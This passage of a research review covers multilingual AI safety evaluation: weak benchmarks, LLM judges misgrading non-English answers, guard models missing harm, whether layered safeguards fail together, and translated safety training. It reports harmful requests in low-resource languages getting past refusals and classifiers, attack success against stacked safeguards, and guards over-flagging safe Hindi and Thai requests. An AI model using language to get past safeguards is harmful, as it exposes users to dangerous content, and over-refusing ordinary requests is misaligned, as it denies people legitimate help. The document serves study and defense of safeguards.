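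Some of MultiJail's prompts are poor safety tests even in the original English. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated the English wording of all 315 prompts and classed 45 (14%) as benign or mostly harmless, though human raters might arrive at a different number. If those 45 prompts never draw a harmful answer, they lower every unsafe-response rate by a seventh, and a true gap of 10 points between two languages appears as 8.6. Including them also rewards a model for refusing a sensible question about card fraud. However, the ratings had no significant correlation with *τ*, so harmless prompts don't seem to explain why some prompts are harder in certain languages.

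Other prompts test ability more than safety. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* sampled 100 prompts from HarmBench, an English test set, but left out the 25 about copyright. Llama 3.1 8B would reproduce English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Counting those prompts would have made the model look safer in Yoruba for a reason unrelated to refusal.

### How well do LLM judges read other languages?

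Researchers have known for some time that LLM judges make mistakes outside English. In 2023, *All Languages Matter* used ChatGPT to grade models' responses in ten languages and listed the method's imperfect accuracy as a limitation.

Many later papers did not check their judges in the languages where checks mattered most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language technology research, and found 33 papers that used models to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or trusted labels in at least one language, two tested only the judge's consistency, and eight made no direct check. Three of those eight evaluated text in low-resource languages. Fifteen of the 33 relied on a single model family, so a weakness in that family could affect all their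 scores.

A judge's agreement with human raters in one language may not hold in others. One team in the survey built a judge to rate conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey covers all kinds of language tasks, and only four of its papers concern safety or toxicity. It classifies three of those four among the eight papers that made no direct check.

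Where researchers tested judges in several languages, the results were often poor. The survey cites Fu and Liu, who measured how consistently models judged across 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3. Consistency was lowest in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. Another team found that GPT-4 leaned towards high scores when people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. These judges were mostly scoring quality. Safety judges may do better, because a clear refusal is easier to recognise than a good summary.

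The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study did do better. They measured its agreement with two human graders by Cohen's kappa, which Chua and colleagues also used:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Over 300 responses, kappa was 0.80 for one grader and 0.83 for the other. But native speakers evaluated only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses. The graders relied on Google Translate for Arabic, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese.

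Agreement was higher in the six languages that the graders read in translation, where kappa averaged 0.91 and agreement was perfect in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. In the three languages that native speakers checked, kappa averaged 0.75. Perhaps the translations removed ambiguities that a native speaker would have noticed. The difference could also be due to chance, because with only 30 responses per language, a single changed verdict can move kappa considerably.

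Thirty responses are also too few to measure how much harm a judge misses. Suppose four of them are harmful and the judge recognises only two. It still agrees with people on 28 of 30 responses, or 93%, although its recall is 50%. Kappa is a better indicator of the problem, at 0.63, but four harmful responses are too few to estimate recall with any confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 9,450 of the responses that GPT-5.2 had graded. Agreement among the three judges, measured by kappa, was 0.78 in English and 0.80 in Korean, but 0.68 in Bengali and 0.66 in Javanese. The judges disagreed on 18% of the responses to the 100 translated prompts with the most extreme *τ*, compared with 10% of the rest. They are therefore least dependable on the prompts where language seems to matter most. Over the whole dataset, though, disagreement correlated only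 weakly with *τ* (about 0.10), so it can't explain most of the gaps.

### Grading the same answer in two languages

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, more directly. GPT-4o first graded answers that ten models had written in four low-resource languages. The researchers then translated the answers into English with NLLB, an open translation model, and had GPT-4o grade them again. If the judge reads the original language and English equally well and the translation is faithful, the labels should match. The table shows the results for answers to translated requests. The kappas for Igbo and Swahili were calculated from the published counts.

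| Language | Answers | Same label | Kappa | Safe, then harmful in English | Harmful, then safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 163 | 72% | 0.45 | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili | 148 | 83% | 0.66 | 18 | 7 |
| Lao | 75 | 83% | 0.65 | 10 | 3 |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 95% | 0.90 | 3 | 1 |

About half of the answers in each sample were harmful, so random labels would match about half the time. The 72% agreement in Igbo is therefore only about 22 percentage points better than chance.

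Most of the labels that changed went from safe to harmful. If the English labels are correct, GPT-4o missed 31 of 93 harmful answers in Igbo, or one third, and 3 of 39 in Haitian Creole. The shift towards harmful was statistically significant in Igbo and Swahili but not in the two smaller samples. An evaluation that grades Igbo answers in Igbo may therefore report too few harmful ones.

The English labels may be wrong too. The researchers translated some of the answers again with a Microsoft service, and GPT-4o's labels for the two English versions of the Igbo answers matched only 73% of the time, no more often than its labels for the Igbo and English versions. Translation errors could therefore cause much of the disagreement, though they don't obviously explain why the changes tended towards harmful. The researchers conclude that the results from the two translation systems support the labels'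 stability, which seems generous for Igbo, where all three labels matched for only 60% of the answers.

Most of the disputed answers were borderline. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. When they counted only scores of 4 and 5 as harmful, agreement in Igbo and Swahili rose to about 90% or more.

Using a different judge moved the results in the opposite direction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read answers in the original languages and labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did in all four languages. In Haitian Creole, translating the answers changed 5% of GPT-4o's labels, while the two judges' labels differed for 15% of answers in a separate sample. An unsafe-response rate depends on how strict the judge is as well as how well it reads the language, so comparing rates from studies that used different judges is risky.

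Native speakers could settle which labels are right, but the researchers had them only for English, Chinese and Hindi. One speaker of each language scored 400 responses, matching GPT-4o's score exactly on 85% in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi.

As in the studies described earlier, some of the answers labelled safe were merely useless. When requests changed from English to the four low-resource languages, the harmful share of answers from the four smallest models fell from 64% to 53%, but the share of refusals stayed near 25%, while the share of answers that failed to do the task rose from 8% to 22%. (Another model sorted the answers into these categories, and nobody checked its work by hand.)

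Researchers can measure some behaviour without a judge. In one experiment, the user asked for something harmful and supplied a web address, and the researchers counted how often the model fetched the page. Across ten models, the fetch rate rose from 47% in English to an average of 67% in six other languages. In the four commercial models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests was about 95% in both languages, so the models hadn't simply become more willing to fetch pages.

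Fetching a page is not yet a harmful answer, and translation errors can still affect the count. For Igbo, the average increase across all ten models was 27.5 points with all prompts and 23.3 points with only those that passed the strictest translation checks. Language models did those checks too, because the researchers couldn't find suitable native speakers.

### Joint tests by government institutes

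Government institutes have met the same difficulties. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the ten-language exercise mentioned earlier. The Network includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In a set of slides, Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, says the models tested were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. It lists three lessons: grading is inherently subjective, translation is imperfect, and automatic evaluation has limits. An earlier joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B found that multilingual testing was feasible but that the institutes needed consistent methods.

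Both models date from 2024, so the exercise is better evidence of how hard such testing is than of the size of the gap in current systems. In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Singapore has also tried an approach that depends less on translated prompts. In late 2024, its media regulator IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence had more than 350 people in nine countries test four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. People who write prompts in their own languages avoid translation errors and can look for harms that no English list includes. But the exercise tested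 for only one kind of harm, and prompts written separately in each language are harder to compare than translations of one set.

### When a guard model grades the answers

Some researchers use a guard model as the judge because it is cheap and gives a simple verdict. This can hide a gap completely. If a model answers a share *u* of requests harmfully, and the judge has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe answers, then

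measured rate = *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *f*

In this invented example, the model is two and a half times as unsafe in language L as in English, but the evaluation finds no difference:

| Invented example | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe-response rate | 10% | 25% |
| Judge's recall | 90% | 40% |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 2% | 1% |
| Measured unsafe-response rate | 10.8% | 10.8% |

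Any judge that performs poorly in language L can understate the failure rate, and the error grows if the judge resembles the product's output classifier. Suppose the model receives 1,000 harmful requests in L and answers 250 harmfully. An output classifier with 40% recall blocks 100 of those answers and lets 150 through, so the true failure rate is 15%. If the developer grades those 150 answers with the same classifier, under the same settings, it will label them all safe and the measured rate will be zero. A judge with the same recall but unrelated errors would catch 60 of them, for a measured rate of 6%.

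A developer can create this circularity even with two different guards. If the guards share a base model or learned from translations of the same English data, they may miss many of the same answers. The evaluation would then find between zero and 60 of the 150, depending on how much the guards' mistakes overlap.

The experiment in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* shows why a guard's grades are hard to interpret. Llama Guard 3 1B, made by the same company as the model it graded, produced the figures given earlier: no unsafe responses out of 75 in English and 35 out of 375 in five other languages. The true gap is larger if the guard misses more harm outside English, and smaller if it tends to flag garbled or unfamiliar text. The paper acknowledges that it didn't check for classifier errors.

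The Yoruba result is especially doubtful. On the 25 prompts from HarmBench's "contextual" group, six responses (24%) were counted as unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker read them. Anyanwu and colleagues, using different prompts, found that the same model rarely understood Yoruba.

The statistics are also weaker than they appear. The paper reports a chance of about one in 770 of seeing a difference this large if the true rates were equal, but its test treats the 375 responses as independent when they come from the same 75 prompts in five languages. The English result of zero in 75 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

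A developer can correct for a weak judge by having native speakers label a sample of its verdicts in each language. The sample provides estimates of *r* and *f*, and rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

*u* = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

For language L in the example, this is (10.75% − 1%) ÷ (40% − 1%) = 25%. The sample has to contain enough harmful answers to estimate recall, and a small random sample of mostly safe answers won't. If the product has an output classifier, the native speakers also have to label answers that the classifier let through, because a judge's recall on those can be far below its recall on all harmful answers. If the same guard is used as both classifier and judge, its recall on those answers is zero and no correction is possible.

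## Do the safeguards fail on the same requests?

The tests described so far mostly measured one layer at a time. They support the fairly weak claim that refusal training, guard models and LLM judges tend to do worse, on average, in many of the same languages. A stronger claim is that a single request can pass every layer because of its language, when at least one layer would have stopped it in English.

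Darapaneni and colleagues make the strong claim using the example of transliterated Telugu, arguing that if the input classifier can't parse it, the output classifier can't either. *SEALGuard* (2025), which presents a guard for Southeast Asian languages, gives the example of a harmful request in Lao that gets past an English-centred guard and reaches the model. Neither work measured how often this happens. *SEALGuard* cites studies of how ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered translated requests, but these don't show whether a guard would have missed the same requests.

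### Why average scores can't settle it

Suppose an input classifier misses 40 of 100 harmful requests in language L, and the model answers 30 of the same 100 harmfully. If the classifier catches all 30 of those, no harmful answers get through. If it misses all 30, then all 30 get through. If the two layers fail independently, about 12 do. Each layer's miss rate is the same in all three cases. If two layers have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share of requests that both miss can be anything from zero (or *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1, if that is larger) up to the smaller of the two rates.

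The weaker claim still matters, as the invented example at the start showed. But even in that example, at least one layer stopped seven in eight harmful requests in L.

Even the weaker claim depends on which model and guard a developer combines. *CultureGuard* (2025) found most open models less safe outside English, usually scoring lowest in Hindi and Japanese, but Gemma 2 was about as safe in other languages as in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* found Llama most vulnerable in English. Language can be a common cause of failure in a product only if the guard is weak in the same languages as the model it protects.

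### The closest tests so far

A limited search found no study that publishes the verdicts of an input classifier, a model and an output classifier on the same non-English requests, though a few come close.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested two defences on six models in ten languages. One was a prompt that tells the model to check its own answer for harm. The other was a small classifier that labels the finished answer.

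Languages that were less safe without the self-check generally stayed less safe with it. The correlation between unsafe-response rates with and without the self-check was 0.88. On plain harmful requests, Llama 3.1 70B's rate fell from 13.5% to about 6.5% in English and from 33% to about 17% in Swahili, so the Swahili rate remained roughly two and a half times the English rate. The less safe languages tended to improve more, but a language with a low rate has little room to improve. Qwen2.5 7B answered more than twice as many harmful English requests with the self-check as without it.

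A self-check uses the same model that wrote the answer, so it isn't surprising that both are weak in the same languages. The separate classifier showed no such consistent pattern. Its best and worst languages changed between versions, and on answers to one class of jailbreak it did better in the three low-resource languages than in the rest. However, Atil and colleagues appear to have trained it on answers in all ten languages, so a classifier trained mainly on English might behave differently.

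Testing an output classifier on a model's own answers partly tests whether both safeguards fail together. The model gives a harmful answer only when it fails to refuse, so the classifier's recall on those answers measures how often it catches the model's failures. But Atil and colleagues compared languages by F1 instead of recall, and they counted useless answers as unsafe when they scored the classifier. They also tested the two safeguards separately and did not include an input classifier.

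*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's tests of something closer to a whole system, Llama 3 405B with and without Llama Guard, in English and the other languages Meta supports. A developer can use this kind of test to measure overlap without publishing individual verdicts. Suppose an input filter and an output filter each remove 60% of harmful answers when used alone. Together they would remove 84% if they failed independently. If they remove only 65%, they are mostly missing the same requests.

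Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, audited Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini as finished products with their moderation switched on. They asked questions in ten languages about the 2024 European and US elections and looked for stock messages in place of an answer, which suggest that a separate moderation layer has stepped in. They found major inconsistencies between languages. But many election questions are harmless, so a missing block isn't necessarily a failure. Outsiders who receive an ordinary answer also can't see the result from each hidden layer.

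Demirkiran and Ernstberger's released data, which include all 489,000 verdicts from their agent guards, may contain more evidence. Their paper mostly reports each guard separately, but other researchers could check whether two guards miss the same steps more often in Swahili than in English. This would compare guards with each other, though, not with a model's refusals.

### Joint failures in other settings

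Two recent studies compared different layers on the same inputs, though neither was about language. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested gates that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One gate used 174 rules to look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were LLM judges. The results below are for 560 actions that a gate should block.

| Pair of gates | Miss rate of each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
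|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The chat model and the guards in a typical stack are all language models, so they may resemble the pair of judges more than the pair with rules. Yang estimates that 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method, comes from actions that are hard for any judge. On another set of actions, where every gate missed most cases, the rules' misses also overlapped considerably with the judges'. The same might happen in a language that all of a stack's layers handle badly.

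Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the whole stack. Extra rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but they caught no action that three judges together had let through. A developer could likewise raise a guard's recall in Bengali and gain no protection, if the model already refuses every request the guard newly catches.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, gave 800 adversarial prompts to each of seven safeguards around an older open model. The guard model blocked 786 of them, while four other safeguards blocked 30 or fewer, including two that blocked none. The failures of those two looked perfectly correlated only because both left the model's own answers unchanged. The failures of two English-trained filters that never react to text in L would look correlated for the same reason, so researchers need to run the unprotected model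 as a comparison.

### A test that would settle the matter

Researchers would start with the same harmful requests in English and each other language, and native speakers would check that the meaning and harm match. They would add harmless requests, because a safeguard that blocks everything in one language would otherwise look perfect. They would also turn off blocking while logging each safeguard's verdict. Otherwise, any request the input classifier blocked would never reach the model, and they couldn't tell whether the model would have refused it.

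Native speakers would also need to label the answers, since automatic refusal detectors can classify the same answer differently. *AfriGuard* (2026) used two detectors on the same models' answers in ten African languages. Its own detector found more refusals than the baseline did, possibly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

For each language, the researchers would then compare two figures:

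expected = *m*(input) × *m*(model) × *m*(output)

observed = share of harmful requests that the input classifier passes, the model answers harmfully and the output classifier passes

Here *m*(output) is the share of all the model's harmful answers that the output classifier misses. The researchers would repeat the comparison with all languages pooled.

Dividing one figure by the other gives a ratio that is hard to compare between languages. If three layers each miss 50% of requests, the observed figure can be at most four times the expected one. If they each miss 5%, it can be 400 times as large. Yang's measure is easier to compare, because it converts the observed figure into an equivalent number of independent layers:

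*n* = ln(observed) ÷ ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. Three layers that fail independently give *n* = 3, and three with equal miss rates that always fail together give *n* = 1. Yang's pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the pairs of rules and a judge 1.8 to 2.1. In the invented example from earlier, the three layers are worth 3 within each language but only about 1.9 over both languages together.

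| *n* within each language | *n* over all languages | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 | About 3 | Language is not an important common cause. |
| About 3 | Well below 3 | The layers are weak in the same languages, but within a language they fail independently. |
| Below 3 by a similar amount in every language, including English | Below 3 | Some requests are hard for every layer in any language. |
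| Well below 3 in L, about 3 in English | Below 3 | In L, the layers tend to miss the same requests, as the strong claim predicts. |

In the second case, a developer could improve any one layer in L and expect proportionally fewer harmful requests to get through. In the last case, the improvement would help only if that layer started catching requests that the others miss.

Some types of harm can be hard for a safeguard to detect in every language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the guard ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 6% of misinformation prompts in English and between 0% and 5% in seven other languages.

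The strong claim is about individual requests, so the researchers would also count the requests that pass the whole stack in L but not in English, and subtract those that pass in English but not in L. Model outputs vary between runs, so each request would need several.

The joint miss rate would probably be hardest to measure in English. Three independent layers that each miss 5% of requests together let through one in 8,000, so a test of 1,000 requests would most likely include no joint misses. If each layer missed 50% in L, the same test would have about 125. Researchers could get better English estimates by testing two layers at a time.

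Fixed requests also can't show what a determined attacker could do. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of six safeguards directly, 57% of attempts succeeded, compared with the 47% suggested by separate attacks on each safeguard. Researchers would therefore also need to test the assembled system, with blocking switched back on.

### Why the layers may not all fail together

An output classifier's task may be easier than the input classifier's if the model answers a request in L partly or wholly in English. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Atil and colleagues noticed mixed languages in some of GPT-4o's unsafe Turkish answers, but didn't report how many. An English answer may also help less than expected, because output classifiers often process the request too. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, the extra changes in verdict after translation occurred at steps where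 the agent's reasoning restated the request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the guards were reacting to the language mismatch.

A strong guard can also protect a weak model. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, the guard model alone cut the success rate of attacks from 74% to 3%, though 19% succeeded with a different attack method. Aziz and colleagues found that models' activations still separate harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages where refusals often fail, so a separate detector might catch some of the harmful requests that the model would answer.

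A harmful request may pass every classifier and still produce nothing useful because the model understood too little of it. *TukaBench* (2026), a test set for African languages, found that prompts in these languages mainly made models deflect more often and affected the rate of harmful answers less. Models can understand a language better without giving more harmful answers. Among the Latin-script languages in the test set, those with more resources had fewer deflections and fewer harmful answers.

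## Does translated safety data close the gap?

Translated safety data closes much of the gap on translated tests. Its effect on text that people write themselves is less certain, and it helps least in languages that the translation software or the model handles badly.

### What a guard learns from translations

Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on PolyGuardMix, a collection of 1.91 million items in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of the English dataset WildGuardMix that keep the English labels. The other 0.43 million come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. Crowdworkers rated 50 translations per language and gave them an average score of 81 out of 100.

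On PolyGuardPrompts, the best version of PolyGuard, built on Qwen2.5 7B, had an F1 of 87 on requests and 74 on responses. Llama Guard 3, the best outside guard in the comparison, scored 68 and 66. A PolyGuard with half a billion parameters scored 84 and 67, so little of the lead on requests comes from size.

However, PolyGuardPrompts is also a translation of WildGuardMix. PolyGuard's training data comes from that dataset's training split and the test from its test split, so PolyGuard was trained on the same kinds of requests in the same style. Kumar and colleagues give an idea of how much this matters by comparing three guards, each trained separately on translations only, on real conversations only, and on both. Each cell below lists the guards built on Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, in that order.

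| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts (average score) | Four other test sets (F1) | Eight collections of harmful text (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85, 84, 82 | 75, 74, 70 | 80, 77, 75 |
| Real conversations only | 65, 63, 59 | 75, 75, 65 | 82, 86, 72 |
| Both | 84, 83, 80 | 75, 74, 70 | 81, 77, 79 |

Guards trained only on real conversations scored about 20 points lower on PolyGuardPrompts than guards trained on translations. On the other tests, the two larger guards trained on real conversations did not score lower, even though they were trained on less than a third as much data. Much of the lead on PolyGuardPrompts therefore probably comes from the English source that the training translations share with that test.

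Kumar and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of data makes guards more robust. The table supports this only weakly. The combination avoids the large loss on PolyGuardPrompts, but elsewhere its clearest benefit is for the smallest guard, whose recall rose from 75% to 79%. These averages also reflect performance in other languages less than they seem to, because half of the scores behind the second column and five of the eight collections behind the third are English.

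Better translations may not help much either. When Kumar and colleagues removed the poorest translations from the training data, one of the two larger guards improved and the other got worse. They used GPT-4o's ratings to identify poor translations, so the filter may have been unreliable.

On tests from other sources, PolyGuard still did worse outside English. Its F1 on MultiJail fell from 94 in English to 86 in the multilingual version. By the estimate used earlier for MD Judge, it missed roughly 11% of the prompts in English and 24% in the other languages. Four of those languages are not among the 17 that PolyGuard covers. It still improved on Llama Guard 3, which missed more than a third of the same multilingual prompts.

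PolyGuard's F1 fell from 72 on the English version of XSafety to 35 on the multilingual version. Missing languages can't explain the drop, because Bengali is the only XSafety language absent from PolyGuard's training data. Google's moderation service scored higher on the multilingual version, at 42, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to XSafety's short prompts. But the English prompts are also short, and PolyGuard scored well on them. Part of the drop may come from GPT-4o's labels for this set, as noted earlier.

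Collections of real toxic text provide a different check. PolyGuard caught 85% of the toxic text in an English collection, 84% in Portuguese, 65% in Ukrainian and 46% in a set of Thai tweets. It had trained on Thai but not on Ukrainian. Aegis-Defensive, an English guard, caught 67% of the Thai tweets, so PolyGuard's translated Thai examples had not prepared it well for Thai as people write it on social media. (Aegis-Defensive may simply flag more text, harmful or not.)

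### From 17 languages to a hundred

A developer might not need safety data in every language if a guard can apply what it learns in one language to related languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) of Repello AI, an AI security company, tested this idea. They started from XLM-R, a text encoder pretrained on 100 languages. They translated MultiJail into all 100, averaged the encoder's activations for each language, and sorted the languages into eight clusters with similar averages. Then they picked one or two well-covered languages from each cluster, 13 in total, and trained the guard on 30,000 labelled English conversations and their translations into the other 12.

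The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86 in English and between 83 and 86 in 11 languages it hadn't trained on, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala. In a separate experiment, Bansal and Mishra compared training on a low-resource language with training on Hindi, a better-covered relative. On Assamese tests, the guard trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and the one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. On Sindhi tests, the guard trained on Hindi scored slightly higher, at 86.1 against 85.6 for the one trained on Sindhi.

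The gap may be larger than these results suggest, because Bansal and Mishra translated both the training data and the tests by machine. A guard can learn how translated Hausa reads without learning how Hausa speakers write. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this limit and point to CREST's weaker results on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark with naturally collected text. The larger CREST model scored 57 there and the smaller one 69, compared with 76 for the larger PolyGuard. DuoGuard, which had the lowest average on the English tests, scored highest at 77, so that benchmark is hard to interpret too.

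Three of the six test sets also can't measure false alarms, because HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K contain only harmful requests. A guard that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because half of its requests are harmless. Flagging everything there would give an F1 of 67. The larger CREST scored 78 in English, 71 in Hausa and 69 in Thai, so in Thai it scored barely better than a guard that flags every request.

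Qwen3Guard's makers claim even wider coverage, with 119 languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a competing guard, puts Qwen3Guard's training data at a little over 1.19 million samples, or about 10,000 per language on average, compared with about 112,000 in PolyGuardMix. Qwen3Guard has done well where researchers have tested it on requests, including the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts and the Malay and Tamil texts of RabakBench. But those tests cover a small part of the 119 languages, mostly ones with plenty of text online.

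### When a guard treats a script as a sign of harm

Translating only harmful examples can teach a guard to treat the language itself as a sign of harm. If nearly all the Chinese text in its training data is harmful, the guard can reduce its training error by flagging anything in Chinese. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes an early version that did this, flagging the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty.

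For the released version, Astroware used language models to write pairs of English requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and with much of the same vocabulary. It then translated both halves of each pair into 46 languages, so that language alone would say little about the label. Here are the results of the smaller version, which has 0.8 billion parameters:

| Language group | Safe requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | F1 |
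|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22% | 0.3% | 87 |
| European | 16% | 1.0% | 90 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 23% | 1.4% | 86 |
| Arabic-script | 23% | 2.0% | 86 |
| Indic | 69% | 5.8% | 66 |
| Southeast Asian | 63% | 8.7% | 67 |

*HaloGuard 1.0* calls the fix "only partial" and compares these false alarms with an English rate of 4.3%, which comes from a different set of English benchmarks. In the table, the guard flags Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script text about as often as English, so the balanced data may have worked for those scripts. It clearly didn't work for the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, where the guard flags about two thirds of safe requests.

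Those two groups are probably just Hindi and Thai. The report gives an average F1 of 86.1 over all languages. Weighting each group's score by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, where Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, gives the same average. A developer who saw only that average would not know that the guard was nearly unusable for Hindi speakers. The version with 4 billion parameters had a higher average, 88.0, but still flagged 61% of safe requests in the Indic group.

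The report's figures don't fit its explanation that Indic and Southeast Asian languages do badly because harmful examples make up a smaller share of their training data than of the English data. The share is 29% for Indic languages and 30% for Southeast Asian ones, but only 27% for European languages and 25% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, all of which have far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a guard miss harm than flag too much.

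Lenin and colleagues trained an output classifier on different data, the responses in PolyGuardMix, and it was also weakest in Hindi and Thai. Its F1 on PolyGuardPrompts was 87 in English, 74 in Thai and 64 in Hindi, and it missed 22% of harmful Hindi responses compared with 5% of English ones. Both guards came from the same company and use the same base model, so the weakness may come from that model more than from either dataset. It could also come from the Hindi and Thai translations in the test.

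Across all 17 languages, this output classifier had an F1 of 83, five points above the best Qwen3Guard. The first version, trained only on PolyGuardMix, had scored 65. Lenin and colleagues then collected its mistakes on PolyGuardPrompts, generated new training examples from them and trained it further. They checked that no PolyGuardPrompts items appear in PolyGuardMix, but PolyGuardPrompts is no longer an independent test of the classifier, because they used its results to guide the training.

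Translating into African languages caused problems. In one provider's Yoruba output, over 27% of translations got stuck repeating words. Astroware also used a model to check that translated requests were still harmful, but in a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The company switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Filters still removed repetitive text and refusals to translate, but no check confirmed that requests in those three languages were still harmful. The seven African languages make up 8% of the training data, and the published results don't list any of them separately.

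### Refusal training across languages

Early results for refusal training were discouraging. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen and colleagues fine-tuned models on translated preference data and found that it helped in high-resource languages but made little difference in low-resource ones. They concluded that the bottleneck lay in pretraining. This matches the second explanation discussed earlier, that the model has seen too little text of any kind in the language.

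Newer work gets better results without translating any responses. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used one model as both teacher and student. Both receive the same harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. This tends to bring out the refusal the model would have given in English. Training then changes the student so that its probabilities for each next token move closer to the teacher's:

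loss = average over tokens of *D*( *p*(next token | Bengali request) ‖ *p*(next token | Bengali request, English request, instruction) )

Here *D* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The full method gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, because these tokens often begin a refusal.

Qin and colleagues trained the models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail's ten languages. The table shows the share of harmful or useless answers for their method, fine-tuning on safe responses, DPO (a standard way to train on preference pairs) and the multilingual method from *MPO*.

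| Training | Llama 3 8B, all ten languages | Llama 3 8B, Swahili | Qwen3 8B, all ten languages | Qwen3 8B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 70% | 22% | 95% |
| Safe responses | 8% | 51% | 17% | 96% |
| DPO | 8% | 53% | 20% | 95% |
| MPO | 12% | 15% | 12% | 72% |
| Self-distillation | 2% | 4% | 10% | 68% |

Llama improved in Swahili even though the training data contained no Swahili. Its rate in Javanese, also absent from training, fell from 39% to 5%. Fine-tuning on safe responses lowered the average too, but left about half of the Swahili answers harmful or useless. It also reduced Llama's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 48% to 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, probably because the model had stopped answering in the expected form. A better-tuned version of that method might have done less damage.

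In the variant of self-distillation that trains on the teacher's answers, 64% of Qwen3's Swahili answers counted as failures, but only 7% were harmful and the other 57% were useless. Qin and colleagues found that the trained model could reason safely about these requests in English but couldn't write a proper Swahili answer. Safety training can't make up for a model's poor knowledge of a language, which supports Shen and colleagues' point about pretraining.

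The method also depends on the model's English safeguards, so a model like Grok, which refused harmful requests least often in English in the tests described earlier, would make a poor teacher. Qin and colleagues list this dependence as a limit, along with the need for well-translated requests. Their method avoids the cost of generating responses, which they put at $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference training, but it still requires translating the requests.

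Their general tests of school knowledge and arithmetic show that the model didn't lose its abilities, but not whether it started refusing innocent questions that sound dangerous. Because the training requests are mostly harmful, a developer would need to check for such refusals in each language before relying on the low failure rates.

### Templates with local names

Literal translation leaves American names and institutions in place, and translation models often refuse to translate harmful text. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way around both problems. A language model first replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. The remaining template is harmless, so a model will translate it. The researchers then fill the blanks in the target language with ordinary harmful terms, harmless terms, or local groups, events and institutions.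 Other models check the results.

The resulting collection, MSAFETEMP, has one part for training and one for testing. For training, 2,500 requests from WildGuardMix became about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, with a fifth of the original requests held back as a second test. The main test set contains 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, all derived from 200 HarmBench requests. The method therefore adds many wordings and names but few new situations. Only about 97,000 prompts in the training part and 9,500 in the main test contain local names.

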